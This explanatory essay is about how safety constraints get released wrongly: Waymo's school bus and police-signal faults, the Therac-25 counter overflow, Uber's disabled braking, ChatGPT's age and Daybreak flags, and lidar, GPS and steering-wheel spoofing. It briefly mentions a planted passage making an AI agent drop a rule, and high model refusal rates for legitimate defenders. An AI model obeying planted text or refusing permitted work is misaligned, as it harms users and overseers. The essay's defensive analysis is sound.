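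Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, but those miles could not have revealed the school bus fault because the software release that caused it came the following month. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that if the failures were new, the earlier miles were driven on different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses.

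Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed an update so that its software no longer puts avoiding a blockage ahead of waiting for a school bus. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

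The Austin school district disagreed that the problem was over. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the district counted five incidents after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because the rollout began that day and took almost two weeks, so some of the cars may still have had the old software. That doesn't explain later incidents, and the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

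The 12 January incident suggests one reason why they continued. The update changed how the software weighs blocking another vehicle against waiting for a bus, but a remote worker's wrong answer releases the car through a separate mechanism. When several triggers can each switch off a constraint, fixing one does not fix errors in the others. Nobody outside Waymo and the agencies knows how many of the later incidents involved a remote answer.

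On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said that every car had the update. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

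NHTSA's count and Waymo's reply can both be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, and almost a year had passed since then, so most incidents could fall after the update even if the weekly rate went down. NHTSA keeps the totals confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. But Waymo's wording suggests that citations continued until about March, months after the company declared the remedy complete.

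If the reply is accurate, the improvement since March is probably real. The 12 citations in the recall filing came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, the chance of four school weeks without a citation would be about 0.1%. But a car receives a citation only if someone records the violation. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry automatic enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching.

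It is also unclear whether the cars are better or worse than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they commit perhaps ten times as many violations, but he doesn't show the calculation. Waymo wrote in its filing that its Safety Board had reviewed the rates for human drivers, but it gave no figures. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's, but that is weak evidence without the number of stopped buses each group encounters.

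### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the hand-signal recall followed a collision. The car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet.

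Neither article explains what the software calculated. It most likely treated losing sight of the signal as the end of the signal. An officer who holds up a hand and then disappears behind a truck has not given permission to go. A system that records only "signal seen" or "signal not seen" can't represent this situation. It needs at least three values for the signal (active, ended and unknown), and it should release the car only when the signal has ended.

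The same distinction matters for school buses, because a passing truck can hide a stop arm as easily as it can hide an officer. The distinction doesn't help when an impostor gives the signals, because deception can produce a clear reading.

### What would have caught these errors?

**A second independent reading** can make false releases much rarer, but the rule for combining the readings matters. Suppose that a single reading wrongly releases the constraint in 1% of cases where it should stay on, and wrongly keeps it on in 5% of cases where it should be off. With two readings whose errors are independent, the rates become:

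| Rule | False release | Missed release |
|---|---|---|
| One reading decides | 1% | 5% |
| Both must permit release | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Either can permit release | 1.99% | 0.25% |

The school bus case calls for the rule that both must agree, so the car would move only if its own software and the remote worker both found that the signals had ended. That might have prevented the incident of 12 January, depending on how the software interpreted the lights and arms, which the NTSB does not report. Waymo could also ask two workers, but they would probably look at the same images, so their errors would not be independent, and the work would double. At 20 seconds per question, two workers who both answer every question can deal with only 180 cars an hour, the same as one worker alone. This would have lengthened the delays during the San Francisco power cut, when requests for confirmation were already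 piling up.

For the take-off warning, airspeed could provide the second reading. An aircraft standing at the start of the runway has almost no airspeed, so the system could reject a relay position that means "in flight". This would have helped in Madrid if the relay was the cause. However, a faulty airspeed sensor could set off a false warning in the air, which would distract the pilots.

In Warsaw, the A320's computer already used the more permissive rule, releasing the spoilers if both main landing-gear legs were compressed or if the wheels were turning faster than about 72 knots. But the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway and were slow to spin up, so the second sign came late as well. Both signs depended on firm contact with the runway, so a light touchdown in the wet could delay them together. Accepting a lighter compression of the legs might have released the spoilers sooner, but it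 would also have made them easier to unlock in flight.

A minimum holding time suits signals that disappear briefly. If a truck hides a police officer for three seconds, a car that must stay stopped for ten seconds after losing sight of the officer would still be stopped when the officer reappears. For a flashing light, the software could require several dark images in a row before treating the light as off. If each image of a flashing light has a 50% chance of being dark, five independent images would all be dark about 3% of the time, and ten about 0.1% of the time. Images taken at regular intervals may not be independent, because the camera's timing can match that of the flashes.

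A fixed holding time adds a short delay at every stop, including those where the signal really has ended. It also fails whenever the danger lasts longer than the timer, for example if a child takes a minute to board and the car waits only thirty seconds. In Madrid, a stuck relay would have outlasted any reasonable wait. In Warsaw, a holding time would have made matters worse, since each extra second before braking uses up about 70 m of runway.

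**Keeping the constraint on whenever the condition is uncertain** would have handled the case of the hidden officer, because the car would have stayed stopped while the signal was unknown. On 12 January the car followed this rule at first by stopping and asking for help, but it then treated a single answer from the worker as enough to resolve the uncertainty. A stricter rule would keep the car stopped if the worker's answer conflicted with any sign of an extended stop arm.

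This rule can leave a robotaxi blocking the road. When a school bus is actually loading, the wait normally ends when the bus folds in its arms. But if the software mistakes a parked bus for one that is loading, the car may wait for signals that never change. It might then hold up an ambulance, which Waymo's features for priority vehicles were meant to prevent. The November update accepts more of this risk to reduce illegal passes. At Warsaw, the lock also stayed on when there was doubt, and the aircraft ran out of runway. A sensible limit on the robotaxi's wait would be to refer long waits to a second, better-informed person, since releasing the car after a set time would let it go while the doubt remained.

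The same choice arises for a whole fleet when nobody knows whether a repair has worked. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. A reader of his article objected that a few rare faults may be acceptable if driverless cars prevent many deaths overall. According to Rivers, Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But the district had asked for a pause only at certain hours, so most of that advantage, if it is real, would have remained.

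Waymo accepted a much larger restriction a year later. California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. None of the incidents caused a collision. The company then suspended freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

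## What happens when a status flag is wrong?

A status flag can switch off a protection even when every sensor works, because other parts of the system may use the stored value without rechecking the condition it records. That value may be false, or it may be accurate but a poor reason to drop the protection. The first kind of error led to a fatal radiotherapy overdose in 1987, and the second contributed to a death on an Arizona road in 2018. Chat assistants now keep flags about their users, and some of these are only estimates.

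### A counter used as a flag

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the equipment for each into the path of the beam. In its "field-light" position, the turntable put a mirror there instead, so the operator could check the machine's alignment with the patient. The treatment beam should never come on in that position. The manufacturer, AECL, relied largely on software to prevent this, whereas the older Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks.

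*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the software decided whether to check the turntable's position. Before each treatment, a routine ran several hundred times while the rest of the machine got ready, adding 1 to a variable named Class3 on each pass. Any value except zero meant that the position still needed checking. A second program, running at the same time, read Class3 and skipped the check if the value was zero. Otherwise, it checked the position and recorded a fault if the turntable was in the wrong place. The treatment could go ahead once the software had no faults on record.

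Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 returns the value to 0:

| Pass | Value of Class3 | Position check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Runs |
| 255 | 255 | Runs |
| 256 | 0 | Skipped |
| 257 | 1 | Runs |

The Therac-25's constraint therefore lapsed on every 256th pass, even though the sensors measuring the turntable's position worked correctly. Since a set-up took several hundred passes, this probably happened at least once in most treatments. It could do harm only if the operator pressed "set", the command that moves the turntable into place for treatment, at exactly that moment. If only the pass had mattered, about one press in 256 would have coincided with a lapse. The machine had six known major accidents in all, with several causes, so the timing probably had to be much tighter than that, and ordinary testing can easily miss such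 a fault.

### The Yakima accident

On 17 January 1987, a patient at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital was due to receive 86 rads, an older unit of radiation dose. Two short exposures, totalling 7 rads, would check his position on film, and the treatment would deliver the other 79. After the film exposures, the operator went into the room and turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment. He then gave the "set" command, either in the room or at the console outside, just as Class3 returned to zero. The console displayed "beam ready", and he switched on the beam with the mirror still in its path.

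After five or six seconds the machine shut down without displaying a dose. The software treated this as a pause, which the operator could end by pressing one key, and he did. The machine paused again, and the patient reported a burning feeling in his chest. The console still showed only the 7 rads from the film exposures. Leveson and Turner explain that the concentrated beam overwhelmed the machine's dose sensors, which then gave a low reading. AECL estimated that each attempt had delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so the patient may have received about 100 times the prescribed dose. He already had terminal cancer and died in April from complications related to the overdose.

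AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault in any of their tests. Some of the best evidence was film that the operator had forgotten to remove from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed new film with the turntable in the field-light position, and the result appeared to match. After a week of checking the hardware, AECL examined the software and found the flaw. Leveson and Turner consider the explanation fairly well established, although it rests on the code and the film rather than on a reproduction of the fault.

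### A one-line repair and a separate lock

AECL repaired the software by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass instead of adding to it, so the value could no longer return to zero by accident. This removed the flaw, but it did not protect against other flaws that might switch off the same check.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, had good reason to worry about other software errors. The 1986 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, came from a different error, which let the Therac-25 proceed before it had registered an operator's changes to the prescription. The Therac-20 had the same error, but there it only blew fuses, because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. In February 1987, an FDA director wrote that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. The FDA required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit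 that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does. The company's advice to hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment remained in effect until August.

An earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, may have had the same cause as the one in Yakima. AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a brief failure of a small position switch, although its engineers found nothing wrong with the switch. It then claimed that its changes to the switches had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude. An FDA official later thought the Class3 fault was probably the cause. Leveson and Turner call this speculation, but if it is right, AECL repaired the wrong part and left the fault in place.

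They advised keeping standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. But a hardware interlock helps only if it is independent of the software. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson noted that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. In such a design, one wrong flag could switch off both the software check and its hardware backup.

### Emergency braking that depended on the driving mode

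Uber's test car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system. Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking worked when a person was driving, but switched off whenever Uber's system was engaged. On the night of 18 March 2018, the status flag correctly showed that Uber's system was engaged when the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk.

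NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons for switching off Volvo's system. The two sets of radars operated on the same frequencies, so they were likely to misinterpret signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems tried to brake. These were real engineering problems, but neither meant that the car no longer needed emergency braking. Equivalent protection from another source would have justified switching the system off, but the flag showed only that Uber's system was on.

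Uber's software was a poor substitute. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to then delay braking for one second, and to brake hard after that only if doing so could still prevent the crash. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

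The other substitute was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had put two people in each test car until the previous autumn, when it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

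Early coverage made the reason for disabling emergency braking sound simpler. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary explanation that it was off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That seems to describe Uber's reluctance to brake for false alarms, not the radar and priority problems with Volvo's system. The distinction matters for the repair because turning Volvo's system back on would not have changed how Uber's software handled an emergency.

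### Would Volvo's brakes have prevented the crash?

Volvo ran simulations with 20 variations in how fast and at what angle Herzberg walked. The collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to move out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

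These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car also approached at 45 mph, while Volvo's pedestrian braking worked only up to 43 mph. But the simulation also assumed that the operator didn't react. A warning at 2.5 seconds would have come about a second and a half before she looked up, so she might have braked or steered in time. Even with less than ideal sensors, Volvo's system would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

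Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with Volvo's warning and braking systems active in both driving modes. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority, so both of the original objections were resolved within months. Uber also removed the one-second delay, so its software braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. In a simulation by Uber, the September 2018 version of its software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg without Volvo's system.

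Each car again carried two people. Uber reported that changing its braking did not increase false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Its report is therefore weak evidence about how often the cars would brake needlessly in faster traffic.

### A flag for the user's age

For chat assistants, the uncertain fact may be who is typing. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, lifts some protections when it flags an account holder as an adult. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that, as of late November 2026, accounts classified as under 18 get ChatGPT for Teens, whose protections may reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting.

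Users give a date of birth when they register, but a prediction model can overrule it. The model uses signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. A user can also verify their age with Persona, an outside company, by taking a live selfie or uploading a government ID. Once the user is verified, OpenAI stops running the prediction on that account. This protects an adult from repeated mistakes, but the flag would probably stay the same if a child started using the account.

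OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version when it could not be confident of a user's age (Fortune, 2025). Tests in 2026 suggest that the default is weaker in practice. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, accounts that testers had registered as adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The tests can't establish an error rate, since testers may not behave like real teenagers in other ways. But a user's claim to be 13 is at least some reason to doubt that the user is an adult, and OpenAI had said ChatGPT would use the under-18 version in cases of doubt.

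OpenAI describes its age prediction as "not perfect" on its help page but gives no error rate. In March 2026, The Decoder relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would mean wrongly lifting the restrictions for about 12 million of them. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, drawing on the same report, says that the rate applied "at one point", so it may have changed since.

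TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults also end up in the teen version. Because ChatGPT has many more adult users than young ones, even a low error rate among adults affects a lot of people. Suppose it has 900 million adult users a week and wrongly restricts 2% of them, or 18 million people. If a stricter threshold halved the error rate for minors to 6% but raised the rate for adults to 5%, it would protect another 6 million minors and restrict another 27 million adults. The 2% and 5% are invented, but they illustrate OpenAI's commercial reason not to be too strict. The stricter setting could still be the better choice, since a wrongly restricted adult loses some content and can often get it back.

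### Who corrects a wrong age?

Adults wrongly flagged as minors have a reason to correct the error. OpenAI notifies them when a new prediction moves them into the teen version, and they can verify their age with Persona. But verification is not available to every account, and some users object to submitting a selfie or an ID. OpenAI says it never receives the image and that Persona deletes it within seven days.

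A teenager whom the system treats as an adult has much less reason to complain than an adult whom it treats as a teenager. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that teenagers get about a week's notice before the protections end, and that any linked parent gets a notice too. If the change is a mistake, only the teenager, not a parent, can verify the teenager's age to keep the protections. The change also ends the parental link, so the parent stops receiving safety notifications and can't manage the account's settings. The teenager must accept a new invitation to restore the link.

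If a parent objects, the system could instead keep the protections on until someone verifies the teenager's age. This would inconvenience some 18-year-olds with overprotective parents, but only until they verified their age with a selfie. It would not help teenagers who have no linked parent or who registered as adults from the start.

### A flag for verified cybersecurity work

OpenAI also uses a flag to relax its limits on cybersecurity requests. A defender who wants to understand a flaw may ask the same question as an attacker who wants to exploit it, so a model that sees only the question can't reliably tell them apart. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. If the work is legitimate, these refusals are missed releases.

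OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access for approved defenders. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Red gives approved organisations access to specialised models that can also help test whether an attack works. Neither level removes every safeguard. As of mid-November, OpenAI still kept its standard safeguards on the more capable Astra model for Blue users and required Red approval to relax them.

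This flag rests on much stronger evidence than a stated date of birth. Biometric Update describes a government ID check, other identity checks, and signals such as the health of the user's device. Individuals also need a physical security key, which makes it harder for someone else to take over a verified account. Organisations go through a separate review.

Even after approval, OpenAI's programming interface relaxes the limits only if an organisation's owner has enabled access for the particular project and the request includes the setting for it. If the software leaves out that setting, GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, applies its standard safeguards. This is a sensible default because a forgotten setting leaves the safeguards on when they could have been relaxed, instead of wrongly relaxing them.

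OpenAI discovered a technical error in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected accounts. Their owners had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval, and OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision. Some of the account owners who lost access were probably legitimate defenders. But leaving the doubtful approvals in place would have kept the limits relaxed for anyone who should not have passed, so OpenAI was right to restore the limits first. It could have reduced the harm by giving the affected users a faster review.

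### When is a flag about the user good enough?

OpenAI argues for such flags in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), on the grounds that access should grow with trust and validation. That is reasonable when the flag adds real information. If one limit applies to everybody, adults get a service designed for children, or children get one designed for adults. Similarly, defenders go without help that could protect other people's systems, or attackers get it too. An accurate flag can reduce both kinds of error.

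A flag about a person is weak evidence of what that person is doing now. A verified security researcher can still attack a system without permission, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse. A wrong flag also affects every conversation until someone corrects it, whereas a model that misjudges one request may judge the next one correctly. An approval that an AI agent relies on can have the same weakness.

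Even a correct flag does not guarantee good protection. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four cases where it should have. Improving those responses for everyone would help teenagers whether or not the system had identified their age, and would also help adults in a crisis.

A flag is easier to justify for Daybreak than for age prediction because people have to prove something before OpenAI relaxes the limits. With age, a false date of birth may be enough. OpenAI could require verification for the most harmful adult content and use the prediction only for milder limits. More adults would then have to give up privacy by showing a selfie or an ID, but a child mistaken for an adult would be exposed to less adult content.

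## What happens when someone fakes the signal?

A child who enters a false date of birth gives ChatGPT a reason to leave its protections for minors off. This is spoofing, which means feeding a system a false signal so that it misjudges the release condition. Spoofing appeals to attackers because, however strong the protection is, they only have to make the system conclude that it isn't needed at the moment. The trigger is also exposed because it depends on outside input, such as light, a radio signal or the force on a steering wheel. Text can also serve as the false signal, as when a planted passage makes an AI agent lose a rule.

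Faked signals also undo much of the benefit of requiring two independent readings to agree, which cut false releases from 1% to 0.01% in the earlier example. If an attacker fakes one reading, the rate during the attack rises to 1%, the error rate of the other reading. An attacker who can fake both can cause a false release at any time.

A fake signal can lift the constraint directly, for example by making a road look empty when someone is standing in it. It can also cause so many false alarms that people ignore the protection or switch it off themselves, even if the attacker has no interest in the protection.

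### Hiding a pedestrian from a laser sensor

Many self-driving cars rely on lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes. The sensor records an echo that returns after time t as a point at distance d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. The car must not drive into occupied space, and it treats a path with no points as clear. An attacker with a laser can therefore cause a false release by removing real points, or a missed release by adding points for an object that isn't there.

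*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that made obstacles vanish by sending fake echoes that seemed to come from right beside the sensor. The sensor recorded the stronger fake echo instead of the genuine one, and the software then discarded the fake as too close. The attack hid pedestrians outdoors with the attacking device up to 10 m away. Against a vehicle moving at 5 km/h, it removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. It relied on synchronising with an older sensor's predictable pulses, which many newer sensors prevent by randomising their timing.

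*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, February 2025) reported attacks on newer sensors and much faster cars. A roadside device tracked an approaching car from about 110 m away and flooded its lidar with pulses, hiding the real echoes among false ones. A person drove the car along a private road at up to 60 km/h, and a pedestrian stood 2 m to the side of the lane. One of the sensors had pulse fingerprinting, which sends pulses in pairs and accepts only echoes with the right interval between them.

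| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: attack succeeded | No fingerprinting: missed without attack | Fingerprinting: attack succeeded | Fingerprinting: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

The attack rates are for 60 km/h. At that speed, a car needs about 20 m to brake, plus another 8 m if it takes half a second to react. Without fingerprinting, the car would almost certainly have detected the pedestrian too late to stop. The results for the fingerprinted sensor are harder to interpret, because its detection software often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. At 20–30 m, the attack "succeeded" about as often as the software failed on its own, so the result is no evidence that the attack worked at that range. But the car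 was probably already at risk of detecting the pedestrian too late. It travels from 40 m to 30 m in 0.6 seconds, which is six frames at ten frames per second. With 13% of frames unaffected, fewer than one of those six would be unaffected on average.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a self-driving vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, with an older lidar. The vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car without the attack, but drove into the car at walking pace during the attack. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The test site was too small to try a self-driving vehicle at higher speeds, and commercial robotaxis may have their own defences. *ATLAS* (2026) reproduces such attacks in recorded Waymo driving data, which allows tests in realistic traffic without pointing lasers at people, but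 a recording can't show how the car would have reacted.

### False positions and false terrain warnings

An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and tells the crew to pull up if the ground ahead is dangerously close. This forward-looking function depends on satellite positioning, according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. A faked signal can therefore trigger a needless warning by making the aircraft appear to be near a mountain, or suppress a necessary one by making it appear to be over flat ground. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists both outcomes.

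In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, a CNN report from April 2026, Hunt explains that the usual targets of these false signals are drones and missiles, and that airliners fly through the same signals. Hardly anyone who sends them is trying to attack the warning. Satellite signals are so weak by the time they reach the ground that a transmitter can easily overpower them.

Spoofing is increasing, but the counts are rough. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* reports that spoofing incidents in IATA's database rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 67% for jamming, which blocks the signal instead of faking it. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* says about 6,000 incidents were reported to EASA, the European aviation regulator, in 2024. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of the same coverage, gives that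 number for 2025. It adds that a quarter of the incidents happened during approach and that the true number may be 50 times higher, or about 820 a day. A researcher who tracks interference told Hunt that it affects around 900 flights a day, but his figure includes jamming. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* gives an earlier estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month, or more than 1,300 a day.

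Crews have to decide within seconds how to respond to each warning. According to the FAA, they must either ignore it or fly the mandatory escape manoeuvre. Both can be dangerous. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) reports that some crews responded to false warnings by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. The terrain warning also takes priority over the warning about other aircraft, so a crew that climbs needlessly may get a weaker warning of a collision. One airline pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes silence the terrain warning with an inhibit switch. In that case, a false position has led people to switch off the constraint, which also removes the warning for real mountains.

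Their distrust is reasonable. Suppose half of all terrain warnings were genuine before spoofing began, and spoofing multiplies the false ones by a hundred. The chance that a warning is genuine then falls from 50% to about 1%, even though the system detects real mountains as well as before. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why telling pilots to trust their instruments is unlikely to be enough. The FAA warns in its 2026 guidance, which Hunt quotes, that lost trust "can be difficult to regain".

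The effects also outlast the false signal. In 2024 findings published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, a workgroup of aviation specialists called the degraded terrain warning its greatest safety concern, partly because the system does not work correctly even after genuine satellite signals return. IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner at 800 km/h travels 400 km in 30 minutes, so it may begin its approach far from the transmitter with a terrain warning that still doesn't work correctly.

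Interference has already contributed to one disaster, though not by causing a crash into terrain. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew approaching Grozny in fog lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings. After two failed attempts to land, they turned back. The aircraft later lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president has said that Russian air-defence missiles were responsible. The head of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation told Hunt that without the interference, the aircraft would very likely have landed an hour earlier.

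In its July 2026 bulletin, EASA advises crews to check their position against ground-based beacons and the satellite time against another clock, and asks manufacturers to assess what happens when interference affects several systems at once. None of this is mandatory, because EASA does not currently consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify binding orders. *GNSS Phraseology* (Franklin, 2026) presents EASA's recommended radio calls, including one that begins "GNSS PULL UP" for a warning the crew attributes to interference.

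The radio call helps controllers, but the crew must first recognise that the warning is false. That is easy at a cruising altitude of 11 km, which is higher than any mountain. It may be impossible in the time available when the aircraft is in cloud, approaching an airport among hills. If a quarter of spoofing incidents really happen during approach, crews need a better way to identify false warnings than their own judgement.

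### A weight on the steering wheel

Sometimes the person faking the signal is the one the constraint protects. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car but requires the driver to stay attentive. In 2018, the car checked this by sensing force on the steering wheel, and it warned the driver if it detected no hands. The Autopilot Buddy, a $199 magnetic ring that clipped onto the wheel, applied enough force to imitate a hand (Autoblog, 2018).

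The ring lifted the constraint directly, but drivers bought it because the constraint annoyed them. The seller called it a "nag reduction device". Earlier drivers had similarly bought devices to override the seat-belt interlock. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) says the regulator sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and Autoblog reports that the company had ten days to respond. Such a letter can take a product off the market, but the car will still accept any similar force on the wheel.

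Carmakers have since turned to cameras that watch the driver's face. General Motors' Super Cruise used one from its launch in 2017, and Tesla began using its cabin camera to monitor attention in 2021. A camera measures something closer to the release condition than a force sensor does. It could have detected that the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was looking down. A covered lens also gives no reading, so the car can keep warning the driver, whereas a weight on the wheel gives a normal reading. But a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and a good enough imitation of an attentive face might fool the software.

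### Authenticated signals

If a sensor can recognise its own pulses or a satellite's genuine data, it can reject an outsider's fakes. Fingerprinting by interval alone is weak because a flood of false pulses will sometimes match the interval by chance. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, built a lidar chip designed to vary the relative strength of the two pulses as well. For each measurement, the sensor picks a random interval Δt and a random strength ratio r, and accepts an echo pair only if both measured values are close enough:

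|Δt(measured) − Δt| ≤ τ and |r(measured) − r| ≤ ε

Here τ and ε are the tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path and weaken by the same proportion, so a genuine echo keeps its ratio. In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 m away, the method preserved 73% of the measurements during an attack, compared with none without it. That should be plenty if the losses are spread evenly, because Sato and colleagues found that an attack had to remove about 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detection software completely. However, Nonaka and colleagues applied the strength check afterwards to data from two separate scans, and have not yet shown it working in real time.

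The method doesn't stop attacks that return the sensor's own pulses. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge this for relayed pulses, and mirrors may get through in the same way. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that flat mirrors can add or remove objects by redirecting the lidar's beams, without a transmitter. Checking incoming light also can't stop the malware in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which sits inside the lidar and waits for an attacker to activate it remotely. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated attacks that use electromagnetic interference instead of light. A more elaborate fingerprint also requires extra pulses, which add laser power that could harm people's eyes.

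FAA's *GPS Interference* notes that the civil GPS signal is not authenticated or encrypted, and that most devices accept it without checking. Galileo, the European satellite system, now lets receivers authenticate its data, though aircraft need equipment that uses the feature. Authentication proves where the data came from but not that it is current, so an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay may still shift the aircraft's apparent position. Nor does it prevent jamming. Authentication would not help with the steering wheel, where the force is real but comes from the wrong source.

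### Different kinds of sensor

A laser aimed at a lidar does not fool a radar, so a car that moves only when both show a clear road is much harder to attack. Many systems instead fuse the readings into one estimate. *SoK* (2025), an overview of attacks on self-driving cars, describes how hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision when lidar dominates that estimate. Cao and colleagues' attack reduced obstacle detection by between 43% and 76% in three systems that combine cameras with lidar. Adding more lidars may not help, because usually only one covers each part of the scene.

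Requiring both sensors to agree that the road is clear doesn't stop an attacker who can fool both. It also makes the car easier to stop, because someone who wants to block a street needs to fool only one sensor into detecting a wall. This may be the more likely attack on a robotaxi company, since it causes disruption with little risk of killing anyone.

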